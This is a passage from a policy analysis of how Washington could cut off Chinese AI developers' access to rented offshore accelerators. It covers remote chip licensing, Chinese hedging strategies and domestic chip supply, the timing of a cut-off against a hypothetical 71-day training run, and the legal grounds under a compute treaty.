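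The number of signatures the chips needed to keep running would determine who could stop them. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign, either could stop the chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, both would have to refuse. If Malaysia held a third key and any two signatures were enough, Washington would need Malaysia to refuse as well, since Beijing would presumably sign.

A dead man's switch can also stop chips by accident. Suppose 2,000 accelerators each renew their licence once a day and one renewal in 10,000 fails. A chip would stop about every five days, and the whole training run would probably halt, because large jobs usually need all their chips. Starting each renewal well before the old licence expired would prevent most of these stoppages. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But the longer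 a licence lasts, the longer a forbidden run can continue after the issuer stops renewing it. The issuer would also have to keep renewing licences through events like the 43-day US government shutdown in late 2025.

Harm to other tenants is harder to avoid. A licence applies to a particular chip, and without the operator's records the issuer may not know who is renting that chip. If Datasection refused to say which of its 15,000 chips Tencent was using, the issuer could stop all of them or guess. Datasection could also move Tencent to chips that still had licences.

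Slowing the chips would do less damage than stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026) object in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a complete shutdown also stops harmless work. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system, including the cache, which stores frequently used data for quick access. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance on some AI tasks by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second. At a fifth of normal speed, a training run with 30 days left would take 150 days, while an innocent tenant would still have a slow service.

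That result may not apply to training, because the simulations covered only running finished models. The effects also varied with the task. A smaller cache made processing a user's prompt much slower but had almost no effect on generating the answer.

### Chips already installed

Data centres already have millions of accelerators that cannot be switched off remotely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that such chips will keep running for a substantial transition period after new ones include hardware controls. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink fairly quickly, since newer chips are faster and companies are buying more of them. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence to run, the older chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years.

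An eighth would still be far more than a single forbidden training run needs. The older chips might also become more valuable to operators with Chinese tenants, because nobody could switch them off remotely. If a treaty crisis came before the early 2030s, the operator would probably be using these older chips, and Washington would have to rely on accounts, contracts and licences.

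## How Chinese firms have hedged

Chinese developers have known since October 2022, when Washington first barred Nvidia's best chips from China, that they could lose access to American accelerators. Many now arrange their computing so that a cut-off would be slower or less damaging. Most of these arrangements also make commercial sense, for instance because chips are scarce in China, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company chose one to protect itself from a cut-off.

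### Choosing operators and countries

INF Tech rents compute from Indosat in Indonesia, and Tencent reportedly rents it from Datasection in Japan. Neither operator has to obey a US emergency order, so suspending an account with either would take longer. But both operators run American-designed chips and will probably want more of them, so moving to a non-US operator offers little protection against US export licensing.

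Large Chinese companies also rent compute in several countries. Tencent has leases in Japan and Indonesia, and ByteDance uses or has reserved capacity in Malaysia, Thailand, Finland and Norway. Suppose a developer divides its chips equally among five operators, each with an 80% chance of complying with an American request to cut it off. If the operators decide independently, the chance that all five comply is about 33%. The developer would still lose 80% of its chips on average, but it would probably keep some. Real operators would not decide independently, because all five would want to keep receiving Nvidia chips, so the chance of losing everything would be higher than 33%.

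Spreading work across countries also slows it down. A developer with 2,000 accelerators in each of five countries cannot easily train one model on all 10,000, because chips that train together normally need very fast connections. But splitting the chips up may keep each tenancy below the November rule's threshold.

Some Chinese companies own equipment or buildings abroad. Suspending cloud accounts would not cut off a company that runs its own servers. Industry experts cited by Asia Times say Chinese firms can install their own server cabinets in Southeast Asian data centres. GDS, a large Chinese data-centre company, founded the business that became DayOne and has kept a 25% stake in it. Alibaba has its own cloud regions overseas.

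Washington has largely closed this route for new Nvidia chips. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will refuse a licence to supply even the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China, though the same company may be able to get a licence to use the H200 inside China. Abroad, it can keep chips it bought before November 2023, when BIS began requiring these licences, or install Chinese ones. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Buyers there would take some legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export rules.

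### Training abroad and serving from home

Serving a model means running the finished version to answer users' requests. Chinese chips are much better at this than at training models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips but increasingly serve their models on domestic ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve its models. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, makes a rival line called Zhenwu. Zhao (2026) reports in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* that systems built from T-Head's M890 chip have run Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, each with more than two trillion parameters.

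If Washington cut off all the compute that Chinese firms rent offshore, most of these models' users in China would notice no change, but the developers would lose access to chips for training the next versions. Ordinary users would therefore suffer less harm, but the loss would also take longer to put any pressure on Beijing. Companies with many foreign users, such as ByteDance, are less protected.

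Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times that US rules stop advanced chips from entering China but let training data leave and finished models come back. That still seems true, because BIS repealed its unenforced control on model weights in November 2026.

A developer could also keep copies of its checkpoints in China, so that it would still have them if the operator froze the data on its own disks. Public evidence that developers do this during a run is thin, and the best-documented case concerns data going the other way, on the hard drives that four engineers flew to Malaysia. But a checkpoint takes only a few hours to copy, so a developer could send one home every day. If it then lost a full day's work on 2,000 accelerators in a cut-off, it would lose 48,000 accelerator-hours, about half a percent of a six-month lease.

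The developer would need other chips to use that copy. On paper, replacing 2,000 of Nvidia's B200s would take about 9,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. The developer would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia hardware, and small differences in how the new chips round numbers can destabilise a previously stable run. Engineers who had rehearsed the move might manage it in days. Otherwise it could easily take weeks, which would give a government seeking time for negotiation the delay it wanted.

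### The H200 and Beijing's reluctance

Chinese companies could avoid foreign operators by installing American chips at home. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered case by case applications to sell the H200 to customers in China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. Sales to China of any eligible chip may not exceed half its sales in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. King writes that licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 chips. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 75,000 H200s would equal about 33,000 B200s, more than twice the number Datasection announced for Osaka and Sydney.

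AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese-designed chips by the time Trump agreed to the sales. Officials asked the big technology companies to consider domestic chips first but did not ban the US chips, and some companies bought them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to rent.

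On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) links the halt to Nvidia's tougher line on China after its previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, left.

H200s already in China are a good hedge because foreign cloud providers cannot cut off access to them and BIS cannot recall them. But a company that counted on buying more found that the supply could stop even while US policy still allowed sales.

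Because Beijing prefers domestic chips, companies that could not freely use Nvidia chips at home looked for them in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Asia Times. Washington has more ways to interrupt their work there. Beijing seems to have accepted this risk in return for guaranteed customers for its own chipmakers.

The Chinese government also supports domestic chipmakers in other ways. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI computing centres, and that the central government encourages local authorities to speed up construction with subsidies. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* reports that the industry ministry has put domestic AI chips on the official procurement list, which lets public bodies buy from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Huang told AP that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls.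 The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

### The 2027 budgets

The November rule has pushed the largest Chinese tenants towards domestic chips. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. Its four unnamed sources gave these details in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026):

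| Company | Nvidia spending planned for 2027 | Share that may move | Likely Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | At least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) | Up to half, or most of it if Tencent loses Nvidia chips altogether | Huawei, and Enflame, which Tencent backs |
| Alibaba | More than Tencent, for overseas use | Not given | T-Head |
| ByteDance | Not given | Not given | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

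None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Hedges that rely on renting would therefore probably recover if enforcement were lax.

Half of Tencent's budget would be about $2.1 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. If Tencent spent the whole sum on chips, it could buy about 105,000 950DTs, equivalent on paper to 53,000 H100s, or enough B300s to equal nearly 180,000 H100s. Tencent may get even fewer 950DTs, because Huawei recently raised their price by 60%, citing a component shortage.

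The companies also expect to build less. One source told Reuters that Tencent's total spending will probably fall in 2027, and Alibaba's chief executive said on 19 November that the company might lower its 20-gigawatt target for data-centre capacity. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Smaller developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot are already warning of delays.

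### How Chinese chips compare

These figures set the two best-known Chinese product lines against the Nvidia chips they would replace:

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Number needed to match one B200 on paper | Availability to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 192 GB | 1 | Rental abroad |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 2.3 | Shipments to China stopped by November 2026 |
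| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | Up to 144 GB | 4.5 | Due in late 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 4.5 | In production since early 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhenwu V900 | Not published | 216 GB | Unknown | Due in early 2027 |

Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100. The difference probably comes from the precision of the arithmetic. The 950PR does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on four-bit numbers. An H100 does about as many on eight-bit numbers, which counts as twice the work under the TPP measure. As with Nvidia's GB300, four-bit speed is a poor guide to training speed.

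The V900 is harder to judge because Alibaba had not published even a theoretical figure for operations per second when it unveiled the chip in September (Downing, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, 2026). Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the most powerful AI chip in China and said it has three times the performance of the M890 (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip*, 2026). Wu also said that one cluster could hold up to 500,000 V900s, but that figure describes the network's design, not an existing machine.

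Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine, compared with 72 Blackwell chips in an Nvidia rack. A version with 8,192 chips is due by the end of 2026. In a system that large, distant chips have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

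Software is Huawei's other weakness. The world's leading laboratories have used Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, for years, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since used Ascends for the later stages of training V4-Pro. Those stages resemble serving because they often consist largely of generating answers and scoring them.

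Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, goes further and claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. That many chips could supply enough computation. If each chip could do 5 × 10^14 operations per second and the job used 30% of that, the cluster would do nearly 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, about four times as many as INF Tech's rented Blackwells. The difficulty is keeping 50,000 less reliable chips working together for that long.

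### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, so Huawei's entire output for the year would not quite replace them. Chinese buyers clearly want the chips for other uses too, since the Ascend 910C, Huawei's previous flagship, had sold out by August (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

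Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed mainly for prefill, the step in which a model reads a user's prompt before answering. The 950PR uses slower memory because China is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor in most leading accelerators. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei might make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028.

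Processors seem to be less of a problem than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older and more optimistic analysis, calculates that China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it made nothing else at its advanced plants. But those dies are of little use for training without suitable memory. Making more V900s may also reduce Ascend production, since Alibaba, Cambricon and Huawei compete for the same Chinese memory.

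US licensing also reaches some Chinese chips. An examination of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. AsiaOne reports that TSMC recently suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers because new US rules had closed a route that let the designers use its factories without individual licences. Only a chip made in China with Chinese memory fully escapes the licence system, though Washington could not switch off the others once they were installed.

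Even this limited supply could support a forbidden training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI, but more than all the offshore tenancies with known tenants and usable chip counts combined. A developer that got a small part of Horinger's capacity could continue a run that Washington had stopped in Indonesia, provided its software worked on Ascends.

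### Whether the curbs hasten self-sufficiency

Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and says the industry is progressing very fast. Analysts and industry leaders in China told Chan much the same, arguing that tighter controls would speed up the change. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that export controls had coincided with faster chip production in China, although this does not show the controls caused it. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks Huawei's effective gap with Nvidia is narrowing because of better packaging, networking and software.

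The curbs could plausibly help Huawei. A laboratory that cannot rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips has to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and its engineers find faults that Huawei can then fix. Nvidia improved CUDA through years of this kind of feedback. Epoch AI accepts that Huawei could benefit in the same way, but says the process has barely begun and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

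Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, and it has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward to the first quarter of 2027. But Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects its per-chip lead to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues that Huawei cannot close the gap, and cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

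The doubters have the better case for the next two or three years. Chinese chipmakers already sell almost everything they can make, so orders diverted from Nvidia will mostly raise prices until memory production grows. After that the outlook is less clear. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could, in an optimistic scenario, produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but that one year's output would be more than ten times what Chinese companies now rent abroad, so a cut-off would remove only a small part of their computing power.

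### Which methods each hedge weakens

Nvidia says its accelerators have no remote off-switch, so the column on remote disabling shows what each hedge would do if future chips had one.

| Hedge | Suspending accounts | Terminating contracts | Withholding or revoking licences | Disabling chips remotely | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from non-American operators | Slows it | Slows it | Little effect | No effect | Operators need more American chips |
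| Spreading work across hosts and countries | Slows it | Slows it | Helps if each tenancy is below the threshold | Little effect | Training runs are smaller, and most hosts depend on Nvidia |
| Owning chips or data centres abroad | Blocks it if the company runs its own servers | A landlord can still evict | Protects only chips already installed | No effect | BIS will probably refuse licences for new American chips |
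| Training abroad, serving from home | Users in China keep their service | Same | Same | Same | Training still stops |
| Keeping checkpoints and data in China | Saves most of the work | Same | Same | Same | The developer needs other chips to continue |
| Using H200s in China | Blocks suspension by foreign operators | Blocks termination by foreign operators | Protects only chips already delivered | No effect | Nvidia has stopped shipping them |
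| Using Chinese chips in China | Blocks suspension by foreign operators | Blocks termination by foreign operators | Blocks it if the chips and memory are made in China | Blocks it | Chips are slower and scarce, with weaker software |

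## Deciding when to cut off access

The timing of a cut-off matters almost as much as the method, because a Chinese developer that expects one and has time to prepare can copy its checkpoints to China and reserve Chinese chips. Washington could close access for every tenant with a Chinese parent company before any crisis, act when it first suspects that a particular developer is exceeding a compute cap, or wait for proof.

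If Washington cuts off access before a crisis, no forbidden training run can start on the chips it has closed off, and officials don't have to work out what each tenant is training. But this stops lawful work, and Washington can no longer threaten a cutoff. If it acts on suspicion, it can halt a run partway through, but the suspicion may be wrong. If it waits for proof, it would make fewer mistakes and find it easier to get help from countries such as Japan, but the run would continue while investigators gathered evidence. The harm from that delay depends on how quickly the tenant can finish the run.

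### A hypothetical 71-day run

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 36,000 B200s from an operator in Southeast Asia and begins a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which a treaty forbids. Each chip can do 2.25 quadrillion (2.25 × 10^15) operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the developer achieves 40% of that rate:

*36,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds = about 2.8 × 10^24 operations a day*

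*2 × 10^26 ÷ 2.8 × 10^24 = about 71 days*

This tenancy would be more than twice as large as the 15,000 chips Datasection announced for Osaka and Sydney. Officials first suspect the run on day 20. How much of it the developer completes depends on when access ends:

| When access ends | Day | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | 0 | None |
| Within hours of the first suspicion | 20 | 28% |
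| After 30 days' notice, as in AWS's standard agreement | 50 | 70% |
| After a seven-week investigation | 69 | 97% |
| After 90 days' notice, as in the November rule | 110 | All of it, on day 71 |

Microsoft took seven weeks to disable services for the Israeli military unit after the first press report. If an investigation took that long here, the cut-off would stop this run two days before it finished, but if proof took more than 51 days, the cut-off would come too late.

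Suspicion could plausibly first arise on day 20, but only if someone is measuring the developer's use. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) proposed that cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours, which they already record for billing, and set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of a threshold. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's AI executive order. The developer in the example would reach half of that on day 18, 80% on day 29 and the full amount on day 36.

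Heim and Egan also explain how a provider could distinguish training a model from serving one without reading the customer's data. During training, the chips exchange a lot of data with one another, often at regular intervals, and send little outside the cluster. During serving, the cluster constantly sends answers to many addresses, and traffic often drops at night. Without such monitoring, officials might not suspect anything until the model was released, as happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

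The level of the cap affects the timing too. The run passes 10^25 operations on day 4. If the treaty set its cap there, even an immediate cut-off on day 20 would come 16 days after the breach. If the cap were 10^26, the developer would not yet have broken it on day 20, and Washington would have to argue about what the developer intended.

### Acting on a suspicion that may be wrong

A mistaken suspension would be expensive but temporary. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an index price of $7.19 an hour for renting a B300, a newer chip than the B200. At $7 an hour per chip, leaving 36,000 chips idle would cost about $6 million a day, or $85 million over two weeks. Tenants with long leases probably pay much less. If the operator kept the checkpoints, an innocent developer could resume training and finish its model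 two weeks late.

Officials could weigh this against the harm of letting a forbidden run finish. If *p* is the probability that the suspicion is right, suspending the tenant is worthwhile when:

*p × harm from the finished model > (1 − p) × cost of a mistaken suspension*

Officials should suspend access once *p*, the probability that the tenant is training a harmful model, is above about 9% if they think the finished model would do ten times as much harm as a mistaken suspension, or above 50% if they think the two harms are equal. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and the formula leaves out how Beijing might respond. But it does show why a reversible suspension can be justified on weaker evidence than termination. Washington might still suspend innocent tenants fairly often, because at a threshold of 9% most suspensions could be mistakes.

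### If the run continues in China

The 28% figure matters only if the developer cannot continue elsewhere. If it had a copy of its latest checkpoint and could rent a similar cluster from another foreign operator, it might lose only a few days. Cutting off access through one company therefore achieves little unless other operators also refuse the developer.

Suppose they do refuse, and the developer falls back on 40,000 Chinese accelerators at home. Each can do 5 × 10^14 operations per second, and the developer achieves 30% of that, for a total of about 5.2 × 10^23 operations a day, less than a fifth of the rented cluster's speed. The developer also needs three weeks to adapt its software.

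| What happens | When the run finishes |
|---|---|
| No cut-off | Day 71 |
| Cut-off on day 20, no checkpoint in China | Day 427 |
| Cut-off on day 20, checkpoint in China | Day 319 |
| Cut-off on day 50, checkpoint in China | Day 187 |

Even with a checkpoint at home, a cut-off on day 20 would delay the model by about eight months. Waiting until day 50 would shorten the delay to less than four months, because the developer would have done more of the work on the faster chips.

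The table also shows how much difference freezing the data makes. Twenty days of work on the rented chips would take 108 days to repeat on the Chinese ones, so losing a checkpoint sets a developer back much further if its fallback chips are slow.

These results depend heavily on the size of the domestic cluster. If the developer could use all of Huawei's Horinger data centre at the same 30% of peak, it would finish around day 110, less than six weeks late. The developer would have to displace everything else running there, but Beijing might well arrange that for a run it considered important.

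### What a cut-off cannot take back

On day 72 of an uninterrupted training run, the developer has a finished model. It can then copy the weights to China and run the model on domestic chips, where nothing Washington does to the data centre will affect it. Closing the account at that point can only delay the next model.

An unfinished model may be useful too. By day 20 the developer has done 5.6 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If it has a checkpoint, it could end training early and release a weaker model than planned.

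The developer also keeps its engineers' knowledge of which data improved the model, which settings made training unstable and which ideas failed. They can use that knowledge on any chips, and it may reduce the computing power they need for the next run. A finished model can also write training examples for its successor.

Moonshot already has these benefits from Kimi K3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing the model. Moonshot released K3 in July, four months before the November rule, so the rule could affect only later models.

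Developers can also gain capability through *distillation*, which means training a model on answers from another company's more capable model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely, which could undercut the chip curbs. Closing an account in Malaysia would not stop this. The American companies whose models supply the answers would have to, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying.

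### Z.AI and Moonshot after the November rule

The first reported effects of the November rule give some idea of what a cut-off might do. Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It had not done so by 26 November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a story carried by The Business Times. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but one of the sources said the new restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

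Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027, according to KIberblick.

Neither report shows that the rule has already delayed a model. One source attributed Z.AI's missed date partly to better safeguards against distillation, and the rule had been in force for only a week. Moonshot's estimate forecasts the effect of losing access entirely. Data centres already serving large Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, so many of the chips are presumably still running. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also blames both the US government and the American AI companies for the developers' difficulties, so the two effects will be hard to separate later.

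Moonshot's estimate that its release interval would double implies losing half its chips, if each release needs a fixed amount of computing and nothing else limits the schedule. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips abroad provide about 24% of China's AI computing power. A company that lost that share would see its interval grow from six months to about eight, rather than twelve. Moonshot may rent more than most companies, expect to lose time adapting its software to other chips, or be exaggerating.

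Chinese companies have several reasons to overstate the harm. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and evidence of severe damage to Chinese tenants would help operators argue that they will lose business. A developer that would have been late anyway can blame Washington for the delay, and one that wants subsidies or scarce domestic chips can present itself to Beijing as a victim. But the same companies also have reasons to understate the harm, because evidence of it could persuade Washington that the rule is working, and because they need to reassure investors and customers.

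Z.AI has given customers a more optimistic account. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match those with two to three trillion. If so, Z.AI can partly make up for the chips it lacks with better engineering.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said more cautiously and on the record that the rule would probably affect the training timelines for the company's next models, according to Chan. Lau was speaking on an earnings call, where misleading investors can have legal consequences, so this is somewhat better evidence than an anonymous forecast. But he also said the rule set back everyone in China, a claim he had an incentive to make to shareholders.

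Companies train models well before they release them, so release dates over the next few weeks will not settle the matter. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same week as the rule, but presumably trained it on chips it had rented or owned for months. Better evidence will come later in 2027. If Moonshot has lost its overseas chips and still releases a much stronger model by February, its estimate was probably too pessimistic.

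### Keeping the leverage or using it

People who want to restrict China's AI development disagree about whether to let Chinese companies rent chips at all. Some prefer renting to selling because Washington can have a cloud provider shut off access whenever conditions change, but can't recover a chip once it has been sold to China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) made this case after Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Renting also lets American companies earn money twice, first by selling the chip to a cloud provider and then by renting it out.

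Heim and Egan made a similar argument in 2023. They wanted providers to identify their largest customers and refuse companies on the Entity List, but let other Chinese customers keep renting. They warned that a general ban would encourage China to develop its own chips and push customers towards less regulated countries. They also expected the United States to reach each new generation of models first, so it could assess the dangers and quickly close access if necessary.

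The other camp thinks Washington should close access now. In Issues in Science and Technology, a visiting fellow at CNAS argued that every day of continued access risks letting China develop capabilities that threaten US security. China is short of computing power, and American cloud services could be supplying what it lacks. This camp is not reassured that Washington can close an account next year, because the developer will keep whatever it has trained by then.

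In a year, the hypothetical cluster's 36,000 chips could do about 10^27 operations, enough for five training runs of 2 × 10^26 each. If Washington allowed the tenancy for that year to preserve its leverage, it could interrupt a sixth run, but the developer would keep the models from the first five. However, any lead those models gave it over competitors could disappear within a year or two.

The case for renting also depends on the US government noticing a dangerous run and acting before it ends. The record so far is poor. The government never required the customer checks that Heim and Egan recommended. Reuters journalists discovered from Chinese procurement documents that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the leading American models when it was released, so the United States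 may get much less warning from its own models than Heim and Egan expected in 2023.

RAND's claim about renewals is weak for the same rentals. RAND argues that every renewal gives the United States a chance to negotiate, while buyers replace chips only every three or four years. But the leases Tan reports in Southeast Asia run five to seven years, so they would come up for renewal less often than buyers replace their chips. The companies granting the leases are also often Asian or European, and they would negotiate in their own interest rather than Washington's.

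A second argument for closing access is that it would strengthen Washington's bargaining position. Tan explains that if Chinese companies cannot rent the best chips, they will value licences to buy slightly weaker ones more highly, so Washington can ask for more in return. Having the legal power to restrict cloud access could win concessions before anyone used it.

Tan also reports the opposing view that Washington can use cloud controls only once, which may be too strong. In 2025 Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List to listed firms' subsidiaries as part of a truce that helped it keep access to Chinese rare earths. Washington can therefore impose a restriction and trade it away, but it cannot undo the warning to Chinese companies, which will rely less on American chips the next time.

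Holding a cutoff in reserve as leverage made more sense in 2023, when the American lead was larger and Washington still had time to build a monitoring system. In a treaty crisis, that leverage would be valuable only if officials already knew who was renting the compute and had an order ready for the cloud operators. Without that preparation, waiting mostly gives the rival's developers more time on the chips.

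### What leverage remains once the rule takes full effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule will change what Washington can threaten in a future crisis, although the bureau did not mention saving leverage for later when it announced the rule.

Without it, the threat would probably have grown for a while. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to Chan. Losing a third of its computing power would make the same work take 50% longer, while losing the current 24% would make it take about 32% longer. The threat would have weakened later, as China made more of its own chips.

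Under the rule, the effect of a cutoff depends on how many licences BIS grants. If BIS let half of today's rentals continue and China's other computing power stayed the same, rented chips would provide about 14% of the total, and losing them would make the work take only about 16% longer. If BIS refused almost every application, there would be little to cut off except tenancies below the licensing threshold. A developer that wanted 36,000 B200s would have to combine more than 100 such tenancies, which would be hard to train on together and even harder for officials to find.

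Fewer rentals could still give Washington more useful leverage if the licences required operators to cut off a named tenant on a day's notice. In the 71-day example, this condition could stop the run when it was about 29% complete, instead of letting it finish during a 90-day grace period.

Some Chinese companies might also move to data centres inside the United States. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this, and the November rule appears to allow it. Because Washington could cut them off fastest there, they may move only projects they could do without.

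If BIS does refuse most licences, Washington could offer to relax the rule for Chinese companies in return for a compute cap. This would also bring back tenants that it could later cut off. The offer would help in negotiating a treaty, but it would be too slow to stop a training run in progress. It would also work only if the chips were still available. Data centres in Asia have been sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and a new tenant with a five-year lease would keep using the chips even after a treaty was signed.

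Washington still has much of its leverage. According to ChinaTechNews, the largest Chinese customers have not yet decided how much of their spending to move to domestic suppliers, which cannot meet the demand anyway. Washington may therefore have more to bargain with before the February deadline than after it, when these customers and their cloud providers will have begun to make other plans.

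## Keeping the cut-off within a treaty, and Beijing's possible replies

To stop a training run in time, Washington would often have to cut off cloud access before it had proof of a breach. A compute treaty could specify when Washington may do this and how long the cut-off may last. Without such terms, general international law would determine whether the cut-off was lawful, and Beijing would choose its own reply.

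### Three legal grounds for a cut-off

No general rule requires a state to let foreigners rent its companies' computers. If the treaty capped training but did not guarantee access to American chips, Washington could end Chinese rentals at any time, with or without a breach. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act like this *retorsion*. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, lists "embargos of various kinds" as examples.

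Washington would need a better justification if China had accepted the cap in return for a guaranteed quota of rented compute. Ending the quota would then break a promise. There are two ways to excuse that:

| Legal ground | What China must have done | Warning | What happens to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Nothing, if Washington never promised access | None | It stays in force |
| Countermeasure | Breached an obligation it owes the United States | A demand, notice and an offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent measures | It stays in force, and Washington resumes the quota when China complies |
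| Suspension for material breach | Violated an essential provision | Normally three months, or less in special urgency | Both sides stop performing the suspended parts |

A *countermeasure* is a normally unlawful act that an injured state may use to make another state end a breach and repair the damage. The commission set out the conditions in articles 49 to 54 of its articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty. But Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that lawyers generally regard the basic right in article 49 as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed nothing.

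The hardest condition for Washington to meet is that China must actually have breached the treaty. A state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk, because if it is wrong, it is the one in breach. A short suspension may be worthwhile even on weak evidence, but a government that acted on such evidence would usually be violating the treaty itself.

A countermeasure may also target only a state responsible for the breach, and a government is not automatically responsible for what a private developer does in Malaysia. The treaty would therefore have to require each government to keep its companies under the cap, wherever they train their models.

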